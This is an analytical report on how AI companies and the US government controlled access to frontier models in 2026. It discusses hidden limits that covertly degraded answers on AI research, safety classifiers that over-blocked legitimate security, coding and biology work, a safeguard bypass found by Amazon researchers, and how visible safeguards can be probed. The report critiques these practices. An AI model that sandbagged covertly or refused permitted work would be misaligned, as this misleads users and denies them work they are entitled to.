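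Individuals who pass an automated identity check can use OpenAI's existing models for security work with fewer interruptions. Those willing to verify more about themselves can request higher tiers. At launch, the highest tiers offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests. It can also help analyse a compiled program for malware or flaws without its source code. OpenAI says verified users still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without authorisation.

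The two schemes are not directly comparable, because Mythos Preview was probably the more dangerous model. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it was the first model that could complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. OpenAI considered its existing safeguards good enough for a broad release of GPT-5.4, whereas Anthropic thought no company had adequate safeguards for a model like Mythos.

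OpenAI was also more selective with its most permissive models than its statement of principle suggests. It first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited number of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In May it introduced the next version as another limited preview, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). OpenAI's approach differed most clearly from Glasswing at the lower levels of access, where an individual could get somewhat looser restrictions without knowing anyone at the company.

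Verification removes part of the objection to Glasswing. If a passport and evidence of security work are enough, applicants have less need to lobby, and a company can admit thousands of people it has never heard of. OpenAI has replaced many individual choices with general rules, which is fairer, but it still decides which evidence counts, what each tier permits and when to end somebody's access. A skilled researcher without the right documents is still excluded. An identity check is also only weak evidence of what a person will do with the model.

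### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic also promised a programme in April for security professionals whose legitimate work its new safeguards would block. This Cyber Verification Program was running by late May. At first it covered the Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. On 6 October Anthropic added the Mythos models and divided the programme into the three tiers described earlier: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

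The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) are far more specific than anything it published about choosing Glasswing partners. For example, a company with an in-house team that simulates attacks must document its security programme, confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give evidence of the team's skill. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application. It can withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

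Some of the distinctions are hard to justify by skill alone. A firm that tests other organisations' security can support its application for Red Team Access with one recent public credit for discovering a flaw, while an independent researcher with 50 such credits can't apply for that tier. Anthropic has a plausible reason, since an organisation can run background checks and control the devices its staff use, and such safeguards are harder to verify for someone working alone. But the rule excludes independent researchers as a group, and they find many vulnerabilities.

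The programme also gives Anthropic influence over the market for security products. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems, and a company that wants to serve customers needs separate permission for each service or product. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves, but it sells its own scanning product, Claude Security. Anthropic may have good safety reasons for this restriction, because those customers would not have gone through the same checks. Still, competitors need Anthropic's permission to build on these models. Approval also has publicity value. In August the security company ArmorCode publicised its acceptance into the programme (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*).

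The original partners kept an advantage in October, when Anthropic said that existing Glasswing members would move to Specialized Access, the highest tier. New applicants for that tier must show that they are authorised to do the tests it covers and explain which tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic tells most operators of critical infrastructure that they need only Defense Access. It did not explain in its announcement whether the original partners also had to meet the requirements for new applicants.

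Much of the evidence that these safeguards block legitimate work comes from Anthropic. When it released Fable 5 in June, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Axios that the deliberately cautious safeguards might also catch some legitimate security work. In July the company acknowledged that many security practitioners do legitimate work that overlaps with the activities it restricts. Verification reduces the problem, but Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still refuse or block work that their tier allows. An analyst investigating a break-in can't always wait for the company to correct a false positive, so she may have to continue with a weaker tool while the attacker is still in the system.

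## June 2026: the launch terms of Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limits on AI research

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it thought no company had adequate safeguards for such a model. On 9 June it judged its own safeguards ready and launched a successor in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had new safety classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, and only organisations Anthropic had approved could use it.

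### One model on two sets of terms

According to Anthropic, Fable 5's classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests, and users were notified when this happened. Members of Project Glasswing got Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, but not those for biology and chemistry. A programme for selected biologists, due some weeks later, would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

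In tests where nobody tried to get around the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests. They found none, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Anthropic made the classifiers cautious so it could launch sooner, and at first most biology and chemistry questions triggered the fallback. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined the company a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

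According to Anthropic, fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions on average. A biologist or a security tester can learn little from that figure, because most people's sessions have nothing to do with either field. Let s be the share of sessions that involve biology or security, r the fallback rate in those sessions, and q the rate in all the others. Then:

average = s × r + (1 − s) × q

If s is 3%, r is 100% and q is 1%, the average is about 4%. Anthropic's figure would then be correct even though every session on biology or security had fallen back. The average could also improve merely because specialists who learn that Fable 5 won't help them stop asking.

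### The limits users could not see

Anthropic left a fourth restriction out of its launch announcement and disclosed it only in the model's system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and safety tests. In the passage, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, Anthropic said it would make Fable 5 less effective on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, and the limits would "not be visible to the user".

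The company said its methods could include altering the user's prompt before the model processed it, adding a steering vector, or training a small set of parameters to change the answers while leaving the rest of the model alone. A steering vector is a fixed pattern of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations towards a certain kind of behaviour.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The overall percentage understates the effect on those organisations. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of theirs. AI developers probably send more traffic than most customers, which would make the true share lower, but it could still have been a substantial part of their work.

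The launch announcement was misleading on this point. It said that Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. Silently weakened answers involved no fallback, so sessions with such answers would have counted as unaffected.

AI researchers found the passage within hours and objected on social media. On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. The next day the company published a revised system card with a list of the changes.

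Under the revised terms, Anthropic still restricts the same kind of work. But a flagged request visibly falls back to Opus 4.8, and developers using the API get a reason for the refusal.

### Slowing down rivals in the name of safety

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the main reason for the restriction. Anthropic feared that Claude would help other developers build models as dangerous as its own without equally good safeguards. If AI models do more and more of the work of building their successors, new models arrive faster and developers have less time to test each one. The company admitted that it was unsure how severe this risk was.

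Anthropic's own tests don't suggest that the danger was immediate. Despite extensive internal use, Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones, and AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. A precaution could still be reasonable, because a model can help a rival considerably without meeting either standard. But these results make it harder to argue that Anthropic had to act before it could build a visible safeguard.

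After the backlash, Anthropic also cited national security. The United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and the company didn't want Claude to help adversaries catch up, for example by optimising their chips, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026). This is a good reason to limit help with foreign chip designs but a poor one to limit an American university that trains language models. The restriction, as Anthropic described it, depended on the type of work, not the user's country.

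Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. The company called this standard in the industry, and most of the policies Klyman compared did have a similar rule. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to refuse this help, whether competitive or safety-related, but had made a serious mistake by hiding the refusal.

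That distinction matters to the argument that a company may restrict use because it is free to decline business. A customer whom a shop refuses to serve keeps her money and can go to another shop. Under the hidden limits, Anthropic would have taken the customer's money and deliberately given her worse answers than she had paid for. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports that researchers complained they might have wasted money on such answers.

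The hidden limits could also have led researchers to false conclusions, which may have been worse than the wasted money. Suppose a university team asks Fable 5 to write the code for comparing an established training method with a new one. If the limits make the code for the new method slightly worse, the team may conclude that the method doesn't work. Other researchers may then abandon the idea after reading the results, and nobody would have a reason to suspect the code. The hidden version was in use for only a few days, so it probably did little damage of this kind, but it could have done a lot over months.

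Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would obstruct the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic said it had targeted only frontier language models. If so, most medical research would have been unaffected, but a cancer researcher who got a disappointing answer could not find out whether the limits had caused it.

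Many critics cared more about who gained from the restriction. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, a start-up that works on open-source AI, took Anthropic's message to be "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it gave much more credibility to the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolistic behaviour. If he is right, the policy also harmed the cause of AI safety, because people who suspect one safety restriction of being commercial will be quicker to suspect others.

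The conflict of interest is more direct for the limits on AI research than for those on biology or security. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 for their own research while the company weakened the public version for people doing similar work elsewhere. The revised system card discusses the original limits under the heading "competitive use safeguards". The safety reasons may still have been sincere, since a company can believe that its rivals are dangerous and also profit from hindering them. But outsiders, and perhaps the company itself, can't separate the two motives.

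Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's policy. He said the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He claimed that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but a rival with access could overtake the leader and advance the frontier. Still, his proposal is an example of a restriction without the conflict of interest, because the company would accept some of the disadvantages of the caution it asked of others.

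In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski accepted that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objected that Anthropic "assumed the decision was theirs to make". This objection goes too far as a general rule, since every seller has to decide what to sell. It is more persuasive about AI research, because the people Anthropic restricted include those who might build an alternative to Anthropic. Restricting them also affects how easily Anthropic's other customers can leave.

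### Secrecy and accountability

A user who doesn't know that a restriction has affected her can't hold the company accountable for it. She sees only a mediocre answer, which she may blame on her own prompt, so she has no reason to ask about a restriction or report a false positive. She won't switch to a competitor or demand a refund. A journalist or a court would have trouble finding a case to examine. Anthropic would also lose users' complaints, which are one of the main ways it could discover that a classifier was flagging the wrong people.

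Anthropic disclosed the policy in the system card, although Engadget reported that the model's documentation did not disclose it. Critics could attack the policy because they had read about it in the system card, but Anthropic kept each individual use of it secret. Researchers could therefore hold the company to account for having the rule, but not for applying it wrongly to them.

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, by the research group Forethought, pointed out that the limits also seemed to conflict with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, under which the model should do its best or make clear where it is falling short, and should not sandbag (deliberately underperform while pretending otherwise). Anthropic had trained Claude to be open about its limits, then built a system around it that concealed them. Forethought warned that a company could use the same methods to make a model less honest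 on sensitive questions or biased towards a particular company or government, and could do so for a single targeted person. Governments might press companies to do this, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

There is still a reasonable case for secrecy. Anthropic explained in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that people can probe visible safeguards. Someone who sees a notice whenever the classifier catches her can keep rewording her request until the notice disappears. A visible classifier therefore has to catch many variations of a forbidden request, so it takes longer to build and blocks more innocent requests. Without a notice, users have to judge from the quality of each answer whether they have been caught, and a narrower classifier may be enough. When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

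Banks have a similar problem with money laundering. In many countries the law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported her transactions, because a criminal who knew would change methods. But the bank sends its report to a public authority, and a legislature made the rules. Secrecy towards the suspect is easier to accept when somebody independent knows about it, and Anthropic's hidden limits had no independent overseer.

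The case for secrecy also fits AI research badly. Anthropic used visible safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, which attackers have strong reasons to probe, but hid its safeguard for AI research, a danger it was less certain about. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, found the cyber and biology filters frustrating but considered them consistent and within the company's rights. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier for AI research too. Anthropic did so two days later.

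A large rival could probably have detected the hidden limits by giving Fable 5 and other models the same engineering tasks and comparing the results. A university team would have found this much harder, so the secrecy was likely to work best against the people who posed the least threat.

### Thirty days of customers' data

Another launch condition upset businesses with zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or Claude's answers after responding. To use Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, these businesses had to let Anthropic or their cloud provider keep this data for 30 days. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

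Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company can detect some attacks only by looking at many requests together. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works, or split an operation into steps that each look harmless. A classifier that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern.

Under the policy, Anthropic promised not to train models on the data. Only a small group of approved reviewers could read it, for example after an automated system had flagged it. Every access went into a log that the reviewers couldn't alter. The Decoder reported that Anthropic could keep data for up to two years if it showed a suspected violation.

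For a bank or a law firm, this could amount to a ban on the model. Laws or contracts often restrict who may hold such firms' client information, however careful the holder is. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the rule, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026). The model did not appear in the internal version of Microsoft's programming tool, GitHub Copilot, although other Claude models did. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* noted that it was unclear whether the lawyers would approve it. Microsoft nevertheless offered Fable 5 to customers through its cloud service.

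Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI continued to offer zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. Anthropic's willingness to risk sales suggests that it took the security reason seriously.

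In September Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large firms such as Wells Fargo and Stripe. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes discussions with every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. The data is still kept for 30 days, but in the customer's own cloud storage and under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans it for signs of an attack. If it finds any, it sends the customer a detailed alert. Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot read the conversations.

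A public beta began in late November. Support for Microsoft's cloud service was still to come, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

The compromise keeps most of what Anthropic said it needed, since software can still compare requests over time. It offers less protection when the customer is the attacker, because the customer's own staff investigate the alerts. Anthropic can still enforce its usage policy, and its classifiers still check each request as it arrives. Until the new system was ready, the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 with no retention. It must have thought the risk from those customers was small, so it is unclear whether it needed to impose the rule on them in June.

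### Who had the influence to change the terms

Anthropic changed the hidden limits in about a day. The people who objected had large audiences, and some, such as Ball, had worked in government or at Anthropic. Just over a week before the launch, the company had also filed confidentially to go public, so it had particular reason to avoid a scandal. The concession was also easy to make, because it affected a tiny share of traffic and left the restriction in place.

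The banks waited much longer for a change, but they got more. They helped design the new system, and eligible firms could use the model on the old privacy terms in the meantime. Anthropic's *Covered Models* allows the company to modify or withdraw those terms. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes individual subscribers from zero retention, even on the most expensive consumer plan. Therapists and freelance journalists who pay for their own accounts may also have confidences to protect, but they have no purchasing department to negotiate for them.

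The visible classifiers blocked biologists' requests far more often, and biologists had to wait until August for a large reduction in fallbacks. Their complaint was harder to settle than the AI researchers' because they objected to a restriction that Anthropic believed it needed, not just to how the company had presented it.

Despite public pressure, Anthropic still decides what counts as frontier AI development, and a blocked researcher has no one outside the company to appeal to. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely. Lambert praised the quick correction but said it had not fully restored his trust. Users also have to take Anthropic's word that it no longer weakens answers silently. For that reason, Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use hidden interventions, and wants outsiders eventually to verify that they keep the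 pledge.

The critics could act only because Anthropic had published the passage that embarrassed it. A less scrupulous company could conclude that leaving the passage out would have been safer.

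## June to September 2026: the US government decides who gets access

Three days after Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to it. For the next four weeks, officials largely decided who could use the strongest new American models. Companies had previously made these decisions alone, so the episode shows how a government handles them.

### A voluntary framework

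On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's aims as protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI. The order directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. It also created a clearinghouse in which government and industry would find and fix software flaws together.

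The order set up a classified test of frontier models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a developer could then choose to give the government a covered model up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" got it. The developer and the government would pick those partners together. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, though press reports often described it as a wait before public release.

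The order stated that nothing in it authorised a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The White House added that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers".

### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later the Commerce Department required one company, Anthropic, to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

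The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and shown how to exploit one of them. The letter did not mention any of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness.

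The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He thought the weakness was grave and that the company had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. Rozenshtein (2026) set out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and thought the facts remained unclear.

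Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau at the Commerce Department, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said the government had relied on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). When asked who did the evaluation, he cited the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the directive and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap, but the government has not published an evaluation that would reconcile them.

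### Is using a model an export?

The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it notify a single company that a licence is needed when an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Officials can send these notices, known as "is informed" letters, privately and without consulting the public. Just Security noted that the department had used them fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

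The military intelligence power applies to a list of countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking ability gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but found no precedent for applying this power equally to Canadians and Chinese intelligence officers.

It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights or code. The department advised businesses in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the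 department did not yet have that power.

The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can ask a model enough questions to train a copy, a danger Anthropic itself has often warned about. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this reply weak, because the rules do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

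Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. This argument could justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from foreign users, which the two sides disputed.

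No court settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Access returns in stages

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what it had to do to regain access, and who would decide. They also pointed out that the law on emerging technologies normally requires public notice and consultation between agencies. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that an "is informed" letter did not require one.

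Lutnick began to lift the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted his letter, which waived the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex. For several days, some organisations could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody could use the safer version, Fable 5. This made some sense because officials can check a short list of companies that defend power grids but can't check everyone with a Claude account.

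The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, fast notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had supported most of these ideas before June, but it negotiated the details while the government was blocking its best product.

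### The experts and the administration

Alex Stamos, a Stanford security expert and former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't also pose. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quoted him saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the directive. He added that if the aim was to beat China, the directive was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". At least 100 executives, security experts and academics raised concerns in a letter to the government.

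Anthropic's tests support Stamos. The company gave the same task to eight other models, including one of its own small models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could produce the demonstration that had alarmed officials. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others could repeat the test on models already available to the public, and the government has not published any evidence against the result.

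The administration still had a stronger case on the first evening than its critics acknowledged. Anthropic had said that the model underneath Fable 5 could outdo nearly every human hacker and that only its safeguards made it fit for public use. An official who learned that someone had bypassed those safeguards could not know at once how far the method would work, and an attack might have come before there was proof. Anthropic had reasoned the same way in 2025, when it added protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous.

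The directive placed a heavier burden on users than Anthropic's 2025 protections did, because it removed an entire model from everyone who used it rather than blocking a narrow set of requests. Such a burdensome precaution needs quick re-examination, and a weekend of testing could have shown whether older models did the same thing. The case for the directive was therefore much weaker by the second week than on the first night.

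Sacks also blamed Anthropic's warnings. He said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April, told officials he had created a cyberweapon, and "spiked the cortisol level". This is partly true. Officials became more worried after Anthropic's warnings about Mythos, and in an essay published days before the directive, Amodei had called for the government to have power to block dangerous models. But he wanted it to act on an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. His April warning also concerned a model without Fable 5's safeguards. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about dangers if reporting them brings harsher treatment.

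Anthropic thought part of the problem was that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale based on four questions: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first question. A government could also use such a scale, but it would have good reason not to let the companies write it alone.

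### GPT-5.6 Sol and its 20 customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 began to return, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and offered it to only about 20 customers, at the government's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the administration had approved these customers. OpenAI did not publish their names and wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which could mean that it told officials who they were without needing permission.

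In April, OpenAI had opposed centralised decisions about access. It now said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, but it accepted the limit as the quickest way to a general release. OpenAI judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks and did not cross the company's risk threshold, although it acknowledged there could be unforeseen risks.

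CAISI evaluated the model while OpenAI's technical staff answered questions in Washington, and the wider launch followed on 9 July. Quartz (2026) observed that having the government curate the customer list went beyond the voluntary review in Trump's order. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, complained that the administration was choosing customers company by company with no law, process or oversight.

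The government's request to OpenAI was only partly voluntary, because it was backed by a threat. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but two weeks earlier the government had forced its main rival to withdraw a model, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway. The request is also harder to challenge in court than the directive was, because no government order excluded the customers left off the list.

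### Who is a trusted partner?

In July the administration went further and began taking over the choice of who got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report based on two people familiar with the matter. The companies had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approved companies' releases. Both accounts could be true, since the government could decide who gets a model first while the company decides when to release it.

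Officials finished the voluntary framework around the start of August and went through it with selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of its contents: developers would store the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several parts of the administration would share the work of reviewing. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Companies outside the meetings did not know the rules, and it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner or whether an allied government could be one.

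By September a place on the list was one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*. A coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that only big companies had read the rules, and that the White House had largely left out open-source developers.

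Keeping the hacking test secret makes sense because developers could train a model to do badly on a test they had seen. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for partners. The government could announce that a partner must run critical infrastructure and meet a certain security standard without revealing anything about the test.

As far as is publicly known, the administration had still not published those criteria in early December 2026. On 3 December its AI task force met six companies that had signed a separate accord with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported deadlines for audits and board reviews but no rules for getting onto the list.

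### What ordinary users paid

Fable 5 came back with a new safety classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passed flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The company admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic believed that Amazon's method had bypassed its classifiers only for the probably harmless requests that they block as a safety margin. It still trained the new classifier to block what it called "routine defensive cybersecurity work", so programmers lost some help with tasks that Anthropic itself did not consider dangerous. The company might have tightened the classifier anyway, but it did so while working closely with the government to get its model back.

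BridgeMind, a benchmark group, reran its coding tests after the model returned. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* reported that the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and its score for reorganising code from 73.6 to 38.4. The group blamed frequent fallbacks and wrote, "This is not the model that got banned." One group's tests can't show how much a typical programmer lost, but the lower scores are consistent with Anthropic's warning.

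In September Anthropic reportedly cut false positives on cyber requests by 60% with Fable 5.1. Its announcement of 30 June hadn't said how much the new classifier would increase them, so users can't tell whether the cut made up for the increase. If the 60% is measured against the redeployed Fable 5, it did so only if the classifier had made false positives at most two and a half times as common as at the June launch.

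### Company and government as gatekeepers

The table compares the companies' access schemes with the government's decisions from June to September.

| Test | Anthropic and OpenAI | US government |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Own the models, but nobody elected them | Elected, but with doubtful legal power over access to models |
| Published criteria | None for the first Glasswing partners, detailed ones for later verification schemes | None for trusted partners |
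| Expertise | Know their own models best | Has secret intelligence and a testing centre, but a weakened cyber agency |
| Speed | Days or weeks for verified users, months for some others | Hours to block Fable 5, 18 days to lift the controls |
| Risk of favouritism | Towards customers and business partners | Towards political allies |
| Foreigners | Served abroad, though Americans often came first | All barred from two models at first |
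| Judicial review | Very little for a refused user | Possible, but no ruling |

The government has a claim to legitimacy that no company has, because it is elected. Voters who dislike the directive can vote against the people behind it, while customers who dislike Anthropic's rules can only stop using its products. But elected officials also need legal authority for what they do, and their authority for this directive was uncertain enough that the House had voted to create it. Anthropic needed no special legal authority to restrict its own product.

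Neither the government nor the companies have all the expertise they need. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware). The NSA may know which foreign services are trying to get at a model, while a company can usually only guess. But CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that CISA, the cybersecurity agency that shares responsibility for the classified test, had lost nearly all its senior career officials.

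Several facts suggest political favouritism. White House officials worried about the Anthropic ties of Collin Burns, a new CAISI director whose tenure ended after four days. Pete Hegseth, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, celebrated the directive. The government also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. But it restricted OpenAI's next model within two weeks, which hostility to Anthropic alone would not explain. Published criteria would let outsiders check whether the government treated the two companies alike.

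The government did worst in its treatment of foreigners. By early June, Anthropic had extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries, and anyone in a country it served could buy Fable 5. The directive then put a Canadian paralegal in the same category as a Russian intelligence officer. A government owes its own citizens more protection than foreigners, and the American public can reasonably expect it to keep weapons from enemies. But that duty gives little reason to cut off allies who were using the same tools to defend themselves. Foreigners also can't vote out the officials responsible.

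The main advantage of government restrictions over company ones is that they can be challenged in court. Legion LegalTech went to court 11 days after the directive and could argue that the department had exceeded its powers. A programmer blocked by mistake by Anthropic's classifier has no comparable claim, because the company's terms leave access largely to its own discretion. But the government lifted the controls before any judge ruled, so it never had to defend its reading of the law, and it could use the same power again. A company left off the trusted partner list is in a weaker position than Legion was, and may not even know whether the developer or the White House turned it down.

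## June to December 2026: restrictions on biology and medicine

When Claude Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after the export controls, it was still of little use to biologists because Anthropic's own safeguards passed almost every biology question to a less capable model. Anthropic had chosen that restriction before the launch, and it stayed in place until August.

### The launch block and the August revision

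According to Anthropic, Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company did not yet have a classifier that could separate the dangerous tasks from the rest. Recognising that a request concerns biology is much easier than recognising that it could help someone make a weapon, so the company started with a very broad block.

The restrictions hurt students, patients and scientists. In June, while the export controls were in force, an anonymous biologist complained in a guest post, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* (2026), that Fable 5's launch safeguards stopped people from asking about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. Anthropic had expected the restriction to frustrate people and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

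A precise classifier is hard to build because useful and dangerous biology often begin with the same work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the parts of a snake's venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash.

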